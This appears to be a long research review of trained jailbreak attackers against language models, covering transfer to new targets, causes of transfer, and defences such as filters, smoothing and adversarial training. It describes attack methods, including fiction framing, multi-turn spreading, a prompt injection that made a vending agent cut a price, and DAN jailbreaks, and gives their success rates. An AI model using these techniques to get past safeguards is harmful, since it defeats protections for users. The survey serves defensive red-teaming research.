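Against the three new models, the largest attacker succeeded on 69% to 78% of the AdvBench requests and 61% to 69% of the HarmBench requests. Its average over those models was 6 points below its rate on GPT-4.1 for AdvBench and 14 points below for HarmBench. The drop was larger for HarmBench, which is a different collection than the training requests came from, and this fits R2J's result on HEx-PHI. The AdvBench figures are based on only about 120 requests, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

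These results are stronger evidence of a transferable skill than R2J's, because a single-message attacker writes its prompt without having seen anything from the new model, so it can't search for a prompt that works. However, the skill is broader than rewording, since most of AdvGRPO's prompts wrap the request in fiction.

The 14-billion-parameter attacker that holds a conversation did better still, with success rates of 88% to 93% on AdvBench and 82% to 89% on HarmBench. Its AdvBench rates were no lower than its rate on GPT-4.1. Like R2J, it reads the target's replies, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar target during the conversation. SEMA, another attacker that spreads its request over several messages, also scored above 90% on AdvBench with all three models, but only 71.5% to 79.5% on HarmBench. The Microsoft researchers take this as a sign that AdvGRPO generalises better to new requests.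 They may be right, but SEMA had already been trained on AdvBench prompts, so some of the requests that were new to AdvGRPO may not have been new to SEMA.

The three new targets are all small models, whereas the attackers had trained against GPT-4.1, a much stronger one. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 because they had found that attacks transferred better when the training target was strong. Transfer from a large model to small ones is less worrying than transfer in the other direction, because people who cannot afford to query a commercial model thousands of times will practise on small ones.

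AdvGRPO also lacks a control, because it tested the untrained attackers only against GPT-4.1. Smaller models may be easier to fool, so an untrained attacker could have scored much higher on Phi-4-mini or Gemma than on GPT-4.1. Training probably accounts for a large part of the 69% to 78%, but exactly how much is unknown.

Other attackers have transferred less evenly. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) introduces TRACE, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to hold a conversation. Attackers trained against a single model did well on that model, but their success on other models depended heavily on the model. Training against stronger models improved transfer, but results still varied. An attacker trained against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did well against Qwen2.5 and less well against Llama 3.1 8B. Training against gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 together improved transfer considerably.

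*TrailBlazer* (2026) reported similarly mixed results for an agent that learns to revise prompts during an attack. After training only on Llama 3.2 11B, the agent succeeded on 94.87% of requests against Qwen3 14B. RLbreaker, an earlier method of the same type, reached 89.10%. But both methods transferred poorly to gpt-oss-20b. An average over several targets, such as R2J's 80%, may not show this kind of failure if none of the targets is difficult.

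### New requests and new kinds of goal

Requests new to an attacker can range from unseen questions on a subject covered in training to requests with a purpose quite unlike anything it was trained on.

When an attacker can train on the target model, it seems to succeed on most new requests of a familiar kind. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained an attacker with GRPO on only 15 harmful requests, then tested it on those and 85 others. Against gpt-oss-20b without added defences, it succeeded on 94% of the 100. Even if it succeeded on all 15 training requests, it must also have succeeded on at least 79 of the 85 new ones (93%). A set of fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 12.2% of held-out requests against the same model. The researchers trained a new attacker for each target, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker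 works on new models, but it does suggest that one can learn a target's weaknesses from very few examples.

In an April 2026 NVIDIA study, Padmakumar and colleagues tested an attacker on kinds of goals it was not trained on. They wanted an attacker that testers could use for any goal described in plain English. They trained Qwen3 8B on 15 goals, mostly about offensive language such as insults, threats, slurs and profanity, and held back six technical goals for testing. Three of these were to make the target model produce malware, code that exploits a web-template system, or hidden control characters that can interfere with a user's terminal. The other three were to make it recommend nonexistent Python, Ruby and Rust packages.

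| Attacker | Goals used in training | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best attacker by validation score | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best attacker trained against Qwen3 8B | – | 37.8% |

Training raised the success rate by 51 points on familiar goals but only 8 points on new ones, which shows that most of what looked like general attacking skill was specific to the training goals. The comparison includes an untrained attacker given the same instructions and the same unfamiliar task, a control that the R2J and AdvGRPO transfer tests lack.

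The two columns are not directly comparable, though. The rates on familiar goals come from the judge with five questions per goal. For the new goals, Padmakumar and colleagues used the detectors in garak, an open-source testing tool. Many of these detectors look for set patterns in the text and produce both false negatives and false positives. The malware detector, for example, missed some replies that contained Python or PowerShell code and counted others in which the target refused the actual request but supplied something related. On some of the new goals, both the trained and the untrained attackers scored zero because the automatic process that prepared the attacker's instructions had changed the goal into something the detector was not looking for. These goals lower both averages and shrink the gap between them.

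The gap within the second column is therefore more informative than the drop from 85% to 29.35%, and it may understate the benefit of training. The attacker that reached 37.8% beat the untrained model by 17 points, which suggests the same. But the researchers chose their overall best attacker by its results on familiar goals, and this led them to the one that scored 29.35%. Anyone would have to choose this way in practice if the new goals were truly unknown.

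Longer training also favoured the goals the attacker had trained on. Success on these goals was highest after three passes through the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker began to overfit after the first pass, learning details of the training goals that did not help with other goals.

The untrained attacker in this study had unusually extensive help. For both old and new goals, a much larger model had written specific examples of each goal and a list of ways to disguise a request, and every instruction to the attacker included one example and one disguise. Much of the adaptation to a new goal was therefore done before the attacker wrote anything. A plain rewriter like R2J gets no such help, and it is unclear whether training would help it more or less on an unfamiliar subject.

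### Attacks tailored to one defender

GPT-Red's prompt injections against nine fixed defenders illustrate the difference between the two meanings of transfer. Wallace and colleagues report that the attacks it tailored to one defender did "not always transfer" to the other eight, so the attacker could beat defenders that resisted individual prompts it had written for another.

This finding is about prompts, since GPT-Red had trained against all nine defenders. The evidence on attackers comes from the comparison, reported without figures, in which an attacker trained alone did worse on held-out defenders than one trained by self-play. If the same holds for rewriting, R2J and the main AdvGRPO attackers should transfer less well than attackers trained by self-play, because they were all trained against fixed targets. AdvGRPO's attackers still transferred well, so self-play is not essential, at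 least when the training target is strong and the new targets are small.

Other tests put GPT-Red in new situations. One reused scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked AI agents, with goals and settings that differed from those in training. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors had, and more than GPT-5.5, an ordinary model with the same tools. The defender was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, so this kind of target may have been familiar.

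Another test targeted an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red had little information about the agent's underlying model. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. As with R2J, the attacker transferred with the help of many trial runs, though GPT-Red's were on a simulation of the target.

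Wallace and colleagues also replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks, unchanged, on several OpenAI models that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models in the GPT-5 series as on the later ones, even though OpenAI released these models within a short period.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The most recent target in R2J's tests was a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into resisting attacks. GCG, an older method and the best-known search for nonsense suffixes, shows how far a success rate can fall. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, early GCG prompts built on small open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG's success rate on a single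 try was 12.67% on GPT-4o and 1.33% on Claude Sonnet 4.

AmpleGCG, a model trained to write such suffixes, showed much the same pattern. It succeeded on its first try with 94.67% of requests against the old open model Vicuna and 92.33% against GPT-3.5, but with only 13% against GPT-4o and 3.33% against Claude Sonnet 4. Using the full query budget raised the last two figures only to 16% and 5%. Fluent rewrites may transfer better to newer models than gibberish suffixes, which are easy to recognise. R2J, for example, did better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. A method's results on GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to its results on later models. Results on GPT-3.5 can also be hard to reproduce, since AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of the same generator, reached only 6.92% there in Huang and colleagues' tests.

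A short search of preprints in late 2026 found no test of a trained single-message rewriter on that year's frontier models, though one may exist, perhaps unpublished inside a company. The closest tests used either a different kind of attack or a different kind of attacker.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) studies an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, though it was trained to carry out prompt injections rather than to rewrite refused requests. The researchers trained it against a series of increasingly robust models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra. Before training against Terra, the attacker succeeded on 6.1% of the test cases within ten attempts. Training against Terra raised this to 45.0%. The researchers then tested the attacker, without further training, on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family. It succeeded on 2.9% of cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten.

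Most of the ability the attacker gained against Terra was therefore of little use against Sol, even though the same company made both. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeded on 16.7% of cases involving the code-sharing site GitHub, but on only 2.5% of those involving everyday chores and 3.3% of those involving shopping. There was no untrained attacker for comparison, so it isn't clear that the training helped against Sol at all.

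A success rate of 7.3% may still be high enough for further training to work. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and the attacker's success rate was slightly lower when it began training against Terra. The researchers did not train it against Sol because they could not afford the queries. Low transfer may therefore protect a new model from an attacker that gets no further training, but not from one whose owner can pay for more.

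*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used harmful requests that the target should refuse, but its attackers were prompted models with no special training. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, mostly on the same 7,826 requests. The strongest family of attacks, a tree search like TAP, led to confirmed jailbreaks on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. In Huang and colleagues' tests, TAP succeeded on 52.31% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 26.94% against Llama 2, although the requests, judges and attacker models were all different.

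The same study includes an attack that is closer to a rewrite, in which the attacker rephrases a request persuasively in one message and gets no feedback. This did about as well as the full tree search on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, but succeeded on only 3.1% and 0.7% of requests on the other two. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests, such as those for ransomware, while both Fable models almost never did. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. A rewriter trained against one of these models might learn mainly about the subjects on which that model is weak. Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less reliable than those between the other two models because the researchers tested it with a different attacker model.

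## Why do attacks carry over to some models and not to others?

R2J's rewriter kept most of its success on new models, but other trained attackers did well on some new models and badly on others. Researchers have several explanations, and more than one can be true. An attack may carry over because the two models represent text in similar ways and so have the same weaknesses, or because they learned to refuse from similar data. It may fail because it fits the original model too closely, or because the new model is more capable than the attacker.

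### Models that represent text alike

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called a representation. If two models represent texts in similar ways, a wording that misleads one may also mislead the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older version of this idea from image recognition. Different image models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help classify images but are easy to disrupt.

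Angell and colleagues tested the idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A single answer would have been unreliable, because for nearly one input in five the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

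An input's jailbreak strength is its average score on the source model, the model the attack is carried over from. The input succeeds on the target model if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or more.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. They took each prompt's representation about four-fifths of the way through the network and found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Linking every prompt to these "nearest neighbours" gives a graph for each model, and the similarity of two models is the overlap of their graphs:

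similarity = links found in both graphs / links found in at least one graph

The invented example below has four prompts and only one neighbour for each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I install a program? | How do I close a program? | How do I close a program? |
| How do I close a program? | How do I install a program? | How do I close a bank account? |
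| How do I close a bank account? | How do I open a savings account? | How do I open a savings account? |
| How do I open a savings account? | How do I close a bank account? | How do I close a bank account? |

The models agree on three links but each picks a different neighbour for "How do I close a program?". That makes five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5, the score for two models that share about two-thirds of their neighbours. Two random graphs of the size used in the study would score about 0.005.

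For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. It is 0.5 if strength doesn't help predict success and 1 if it separates successes from failures perfectly. The 20 models form 380 pairs of source and target, which the researchers reduced to 190 by averaging the two directions.

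No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. So a developer can't assume that a model is safe from another model's jailbreaks just because the two are dissimilar. Transfer rose more steadily with similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which allows just 15 comparisons, and three of the six are Llama models of the same size.

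The measure shows whether the same inputs tend to succeed on both models, but not how many succeed. A target on which only 1% of the inputs work would still score a perfect 1 if those were the strongest inputs on the source. Similarity may therefore predict which jailbreaks work on a model, while their overall success rate may depend on something else.

Similar models often come from the same developer and have similar training, which could produce the same correlation. But Angell and colleagues found that making two models more alike raised transfer in all three pairs they tried, which is some evidence that similarity itself matters. The relationship may look a little stronger than it is, because they chose the network depth that best predicted transfer.

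When models are fine-tuned from the same base model, the base model's representations can be enough to predict whether an attack will carry over. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 chat model. A small classifier used the base model's representation of a jailbreak to predict whether the jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned model left out of its training, and it was right about 75% of the time. A company that fine-tunes a public model may therefore inherit weaknesses that an attacker can study in the original.

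Even when two models have similar representations, vectors taken from one may not work in the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) replaced the words of an attack with 80 learned vectors, optimised them on one model and inserted them into other models that use vectors of the same length. They did not seem to work there, although text jailbreaks often transfer. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' result because their measure ignores the coordinates that each model uses. Two models can agree on which texts are alike and still encode them differently, much as two maps of a city can use different grids. Each model converts text into its own coordinates, but a copied vector is still in the coordinates of the model it came from.

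### Same training data, different weaknesses

If a model's weaknesses come from its training data, the same jailbreaks should work on any two models trained on the same data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 models with a billion parameters each. The researchers used 25 datasets for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained three models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

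They sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and recorded how often the model did not refuse. The table shows how closely these rates agreed between two models, after a correction for sampling noise. In the last column, a prompt is reliable if the model did not refuse it in at least 90% of attempts.

| What the two models have in common, besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model |
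|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Models with the same data and safety training therefore still had different weaknesses. Changing the pretraining run made much more difference than also changing the dataset. Even repeating a run from its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, presumably because tiny numerical differences build up over training. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a second model from the same run 67% of the time, but only 27% when the second model came from a different run on the same data.

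The most effective tenth of the prompts still worked 93% as often on a model from a different run as on the original. The shared safety training may explain some of this overlap, but so may the models' common architecture, and some jailbreaks may work well against any model. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for three of the pretrained models, the gap between same-run and different-run pairs hardly changed (0.178, compared with 0.175), so the effect of the run is not specific to one safety dataset. This comparison does not show how much two models would differ if each had learned to refuse from different data.

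The dataset accounted for about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates. A developer could choose data that makes jailbreaks succeed less often overall and still be unable to predict which ones will work.

Chang and colleagues also traced part of the difference between runs to the models' internal representations. Earlier research found that a model's tendency to refuse often corresponds to a particular direction in these representations. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues measured how far one model's representation lay along that direction, then set another model's value to match. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation between the models' weaknesses from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, about halfway to the level for two models from the same run. Nine more pairs gave nearly the same result, and assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the models agree less.

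This is some of the best evidence that representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. However, the models were small, and this experiment used only one pretraining dataset. The judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels. When the researchers themselves labelled 1,200 answers from four models, models from the same run still agreed with each other more than models from different runs did.

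### Attacks that fit one model too closely

An attack can also fail to transfer because it was overfitted to details of a single model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for this overfitting by removing parts of a prompt and measuring how much the model's interpretation of its intent changed. In one example, a nonsense suffix made by GCG for the smallest Llama 2 chat model accounted for 63% of the total influence on that model, but only 35% on the next larger one. Swapping the two halves of the suffix lowered its influence on the original model to 40%. The effect seems to have depended on both the exact sequence of symbols and the original model's weights.

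The researchers then developed attacks against the smallest Llama 2 chat model and tried them on other models. The table shows success rates on AdvBench, measured by phrase search.

| Target | GCG (nonsense suffixes) | PAIR (fluent scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
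| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

PAIR's fluent prompts transferred much more evenly across models than the suffixes did, which is encouraging for anyone training a rewriter. But the answers they got averaged only 1.5 to 2.4 out of 5 for harmfulness, so many of these successes were probably of little use to an attacker.

Overfitting alone cannot explain the GCG column, because a target's own resistance can matter more than its similarity to the source model. The suffixes failed on Llama 2 13B, a close relative of the model they came from, but nearly always worked on Vicuna and Mistral. Vicuna 13B and the Llama 2 13B chat model share the same pretrained base, but Meta did much more in later training to make its version refuse.

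Lin and colleagues also measured how much each token's influence changed between the source and target models, and added up the changes over the whole prompt. The total was 12,936 for GCG and 9,265 for PAIR, but 1,868 for their own attack, which replaces some words of the request with synonyms. They take this as evidence that their attack overfits less. However, longer prompts tend to have larger totals, and the synonym attack adds no extra text, so the comparison partly measures prompt length.

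In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame poor transfer on the goal that researchers usually set for a gradient search. The search tries to make the model begin its answer with exact words chosen in advance, so it penalises a harmful answer that begins differently. This can steer the search towards prompts that suit one model's phrasing. Relaxing this requirement raised the average success rate on seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3% for attacks developed on Llama 3 8B.

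The relaxed search also produced stronger attacks on Llama 3 8B itself, raising the success rate from 31.5% to 85.2%. The success rate on other models was 58% of the rate on Llama 3 8B before the change and 59% after it, so the stronger attacks could explain the whole gain on other models. Attacks made on Llama 2 better support the overfitting explanation, because the same ratio rose from 40% to 64%.

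A rewriter has fewer ways to overfit than a suffix search, because its text has to stay fluent and keep its meaning, but it can still overfit to a particular target. Training on a target gave R2J's attackers an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points against that target, and many attacks that GPT-Red tailored to one defender failed on others.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

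A capable model may be better at recognising what a disguised request is for. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were open models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing but had not trained to attack. They followed the instructions of four existing methods, including PAIR and TAP, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

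This experiment shows how an attacker's success changes as its targets improve. It doesn't test whether prompts transfer between models, because each attacker wrote new prompts for each target. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often. Success fell gradually as a target's score approached the strongest attacker's 62%, then steeply once it passed that level.

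To model this, the researchers converted each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), known as its logit, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. A typical target in the study followed this curve:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

The next table applies the formula to an attacker that scores 62%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
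|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results for commercial reasoning models more capable than any of the attackers. This is a good sign that the pattern holds beyond the Qwen2.5 models.

The trend does not prove that capability itself protects a model, because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers have usually also put more work into safety. Companies rarely publish how much. Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were far more resistant than their scores predicted. Llama 2 is known for refusing too much, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Strong safety training can apparently protect even a fairly weak model.

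### Why R2J seemed to find stronger targets easier

Huang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in R2J's results, but the choice of targets may explain much of it. Three of R2J's nine targets were among Panfilov and colleagues' four exceptions, and these three were the least capable models in the set or close to it. On the remaining targets, the attacker trained on GPT-3.5 succeeded 78% to 90% of the time. Even among these, capability is a poor predictor of success, as GPT-4o mini is less capable than GPT-4o but was slightly easier to attack.

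R2J's targets were also older than those of Panfilov and colleagues, who included reasoning models from 2025. Attack success declines as targets become more capable and developers respond to earlier attacks, so tests on older models may show little of that decline.

Training the attacker could also make a real difference. Llama 3 8B is far less capable than GPT-4o, so the curve would predict a low success rate, yet R2J reached 85% with it. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover a weak model trained into a strong attacker, but add that existing attackers of this kind often transfer poorly to newer targets. AdvGRPO's training more than quadrupled the smallest attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench. It is unlikely to have improved the attacker's general knowledge nearly as much, so MMLU-Pro can seriously underestimate a trained attacker.

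The studies also used different judges. R2J's success rates come from a phrase search, which can hide a decline in the quality of the answers. By this method, Lin and colleagues' synonym attack had a success rate of 100% on Llama 2 13B and 97.7% on GPT-4, but the average harmfulness of the answers was 3.87 on Llama 2 13B and 2.53 on GPT-4. Panfilov and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, which would probably have rejected many of the weaker answers.

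The phrase search can't be the whole explanation, because R2J's harmfulness marks were also higher on stronger targets. With the attacker trained on GPT-3.5, the marks averaged 3.2 to 3.6 on the three Llama models and 4.3 to 4.4 on the two versions of GPT-4o. Some of that rise may reflect the quality of the answers, since a capable model that complies will usually give a fuller answer than a weak one. A fuller answer earns a higher mark and ends R2J's search sooner.

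In Panfilov and colleagues' study, too, poor answers from weak models would have made weak targets look safer than they were. The study still found that weaker targets were easier to attack, and it covered far more models than R2J did, so its trend is the better guide for prompted attackers. Neither study settles whether the trend holds for trained attackers, because R2J tested too few targets and Panfilov and colleagues did not train any attackers.

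Small models may also be poor stand-ins for larger ones, regardless of which is easier to attack. Chang and colleagues compared their models' weaknesses with those of OLMo 2 1B, a public model with similar training. The correlation was 0.672 for their models of the same size, 0.438 for those with 300 million parameters and 0.318 for those with 150 million. Someone who practises on a much smaller model may therefore find weaknesses that the target does not have.

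### Fixed prompts and learned rewrites

The evidence on similarity, training runs and overfitting comes almost entirely from fixed prompts. Angell et al. and Chang et al. used existing collections of attacks, many of which rely on role-play or unusual formatting. Lin et al. and Yang et al. optimised prompts on one model and sent them unchanged to others. Differences between models that stop a fixed prompt from working may matter less when an attacker model has 30 attempts at rewriting the request.

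R2J's harmfulness scores offer a rough test of whether a learned rewriter's attacks transfer better to models similar to the one it was trained on. On all five OpenAI models, the attacker trained on GPT-3.5 scored 0.16 to 0.52 points higher than the one trained on Llama 2. On both Llama 2 models, the attacker trained on Llama 2 scored about 0.4 points higher. The two attackers scored nearly the same on Google's Gemini Pro, which belongs to neither family, and on Llama 3 8B.

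This is consistent with models from the same family sharing weaknesses that a rewriter can learn. The pattern is less clear in the success rates, because the attacker trained on Llama 2 was one point behind the other on Llama 2 13B. Some of these gaps could also be due to chance, since there was only one attacker for each training target.

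## Which defences hold against fluent rewrites?

Researchers designed many jailbreak defences to stop strings of nonsense characters, such as those that GCG adds to a request. Some block improbable text. Others alter the prompt before the model reads it, because a nonsense string often stops working when a few characters change. A fluent rewrite reads like an ordinary question and keeps its meaning after small changes, so a defence against it has to check what the user wants or what the answer contains.

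### Filters for improbable text

The usual measure of how improbable a text looks is its perplexity. A language model reads the prompt and gives each of its n tokens a probability, based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG's strings score above 1,000. A question like "How do I stop a subprocess that my program launched?" would score far lower, as would a fluent rewrite of a harmful request.

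Some filters also use length, because prompts that invent a scenario are usually long. Huang and colleagues plotted length against perplexity for several attacks on Llama 2. AutoDAN's prompts stood out for their perplexity, and PAIR's and TAP's stood out for their length. R2J's rewrites overlapped with the original AdvBench requests, so no threshold on either measure would separate the rewrites from the originals.

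Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, with five thresholds and six target models, and it detected none of them. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch fluent text would also block ordinary users' prompts. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, a filter with a threshold of 175.6 already blocked 12% of harmless prompts.

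### Altering the prompt

Huang and colleagues also tested three defences that change the prompt, using R2J's rewrites of the AdvBench requests. The target was GPT-3.5.

| Defence | ASR | Harmfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.54% | 4.20 |
| Paraphrasing | 86.15% | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 76.92% | 3.52 |
| Random deletion of tokens | 73.85% | 3.76 |

Paraphrasing lowered the number of successful attacks from 450 to 448. Back-translation, which usually means translating a text into another language and back, lowered it to 400, and random deletion lowered it to 384. With either of those last two defences, the attack still worked on about three-quarters of the requests. Deleting words can also spoil a harmless prompt, and the test did not measure that effect.

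SmoothLLM, the defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers, shows why fluent text is a difficult case. Let a be the chance that the changes stop the attack in one copy. If the N copies are independent, the chance that at least half of them are safe is

sum, for t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 80%, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With a = 10%, it works 0.2% of the time, so the vote makes a weak defence weaker. A few wrong letters may ruin a nonsense string, but they leave the question about the subprocess perfectly readable.

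Some fluent rewrites survive defences that alter the prompt less well than R2J's do. The untrained search behind ArrAttack did well against an undefended Llama 2 but much worse against models with these defences. Some of its rewrites may have got past the model so narrowly that a small change brought back the refusal. Altering the prompt can therefore stop some rewrites, but ArrAttack shows that an attacker can select for those that survive.

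### An audit of six defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published the broadest recent test of such defences. They ran six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which produced 13,800 records. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about an attack and what the data should look like if that assumption fails. The 100 prompts used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrase, and came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, rather than from a trained rewriter.

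Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so a defence could increase refusals only on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table covers the five defences for single messages, and the mean is over all six models.

| Defence | How it works | Mean ASR | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes characters, then takes a vote | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
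| Erase-and-Check | Deletes the end of the prompt and checks the rest | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, then takes a vote | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt, then takes a vote | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

None of the defences lowered the mean by more than 2.67 points. The clearest single improvement was on Granite, which fell from 56% to 28% when the model had to fill in hidden words, but the same defence coincided with a rise on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues explain that the most natural way to complete a fluent prompt is to restore what it said, which also restores the attack. Erase-and-Check gave the same mean whether it deleted 10% or 50% of the prompt, which would be expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text.

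In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, but this is doubtful. Five of the 11 increases occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which only block prompts and so cannot make a model more willing to answer. Those increases, which were as large as 11 points, must come from something else, such as random variation in the answers or mistakes by the judge. Phi-4's rise of 14 points under SmoothLLM is only slightly larger. A difference that size would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one such result in 30 comparisons is unsurprising.

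The finding that these defences give little protection is more certain, at least for these prompts. The operator's choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. But the prompts were public, so developers may have trained the four resistant models on similar ones, and a rewriter that produces new wordings could do better against those models. The audit did not measure how many harmless requests the single-message defences blocked.

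The sixth defence monitors conversations in which the attacker spreads a request over four messages. Of 6,000 such conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of those. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single messages, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations.

### Training the model on rewrites

A developer can also train the target itself to refuse rewrites. Huang and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 with little safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with safe replies. They trained one copy on the original AdvBench requests and another on R2J's rewrites of them. The table shows success rates on three collections not used in this training.

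| Test requests | Before | After original requests | After R2J rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 64.00% | 23.09% | 15.27% |
| DangerousQA | 58.00% | 19.00% | 13.50% |
| HEx-PHI | 58.48% | 13.03% | 7.58% |
| Average | 60.16% | 18.37% | 12.11% |

The average fell by 48 points, and ordinary refusal data accounts for 42 of them. The rewrites usefully removed about a third of the remaining successful attacks, but they may have helped only because they are more varied than AdvBench, which repeats many of its requests.

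Huang and colleagues also appear to have tested the retrained model only on the original requests, although the training was meant to stop rewritten ones. They report no run of an R2J attacker against it, whether the existing attacker or a new one trained on the retrained model. The experiment therefore shows that rewrites make good refusal data, but not that the resulting model resists rewriting. The researchers also didn't check whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

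### Defenders trained alongside an attacker

Co-training should help with the first of these problems, because the attacker keeps adapting while the defender learns. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. On harmful requests, its reward was higher the less its answer served the attacker's goal. Each batch also included harmless requests, where it was rewarded for relevant and detailed answers, so a defender that refused everything would miss that reward.

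The next table compares the results with those of two earlier methods. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, while AdvGame trains two models by preference optimisation. DAN is a set of role-play jailbreaks named after the phrase "Do Anything Now". The last two columns show how often each defender refused harmless requests that look harmful.

| Defender | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak refused | Harmless XSTest refused |
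|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
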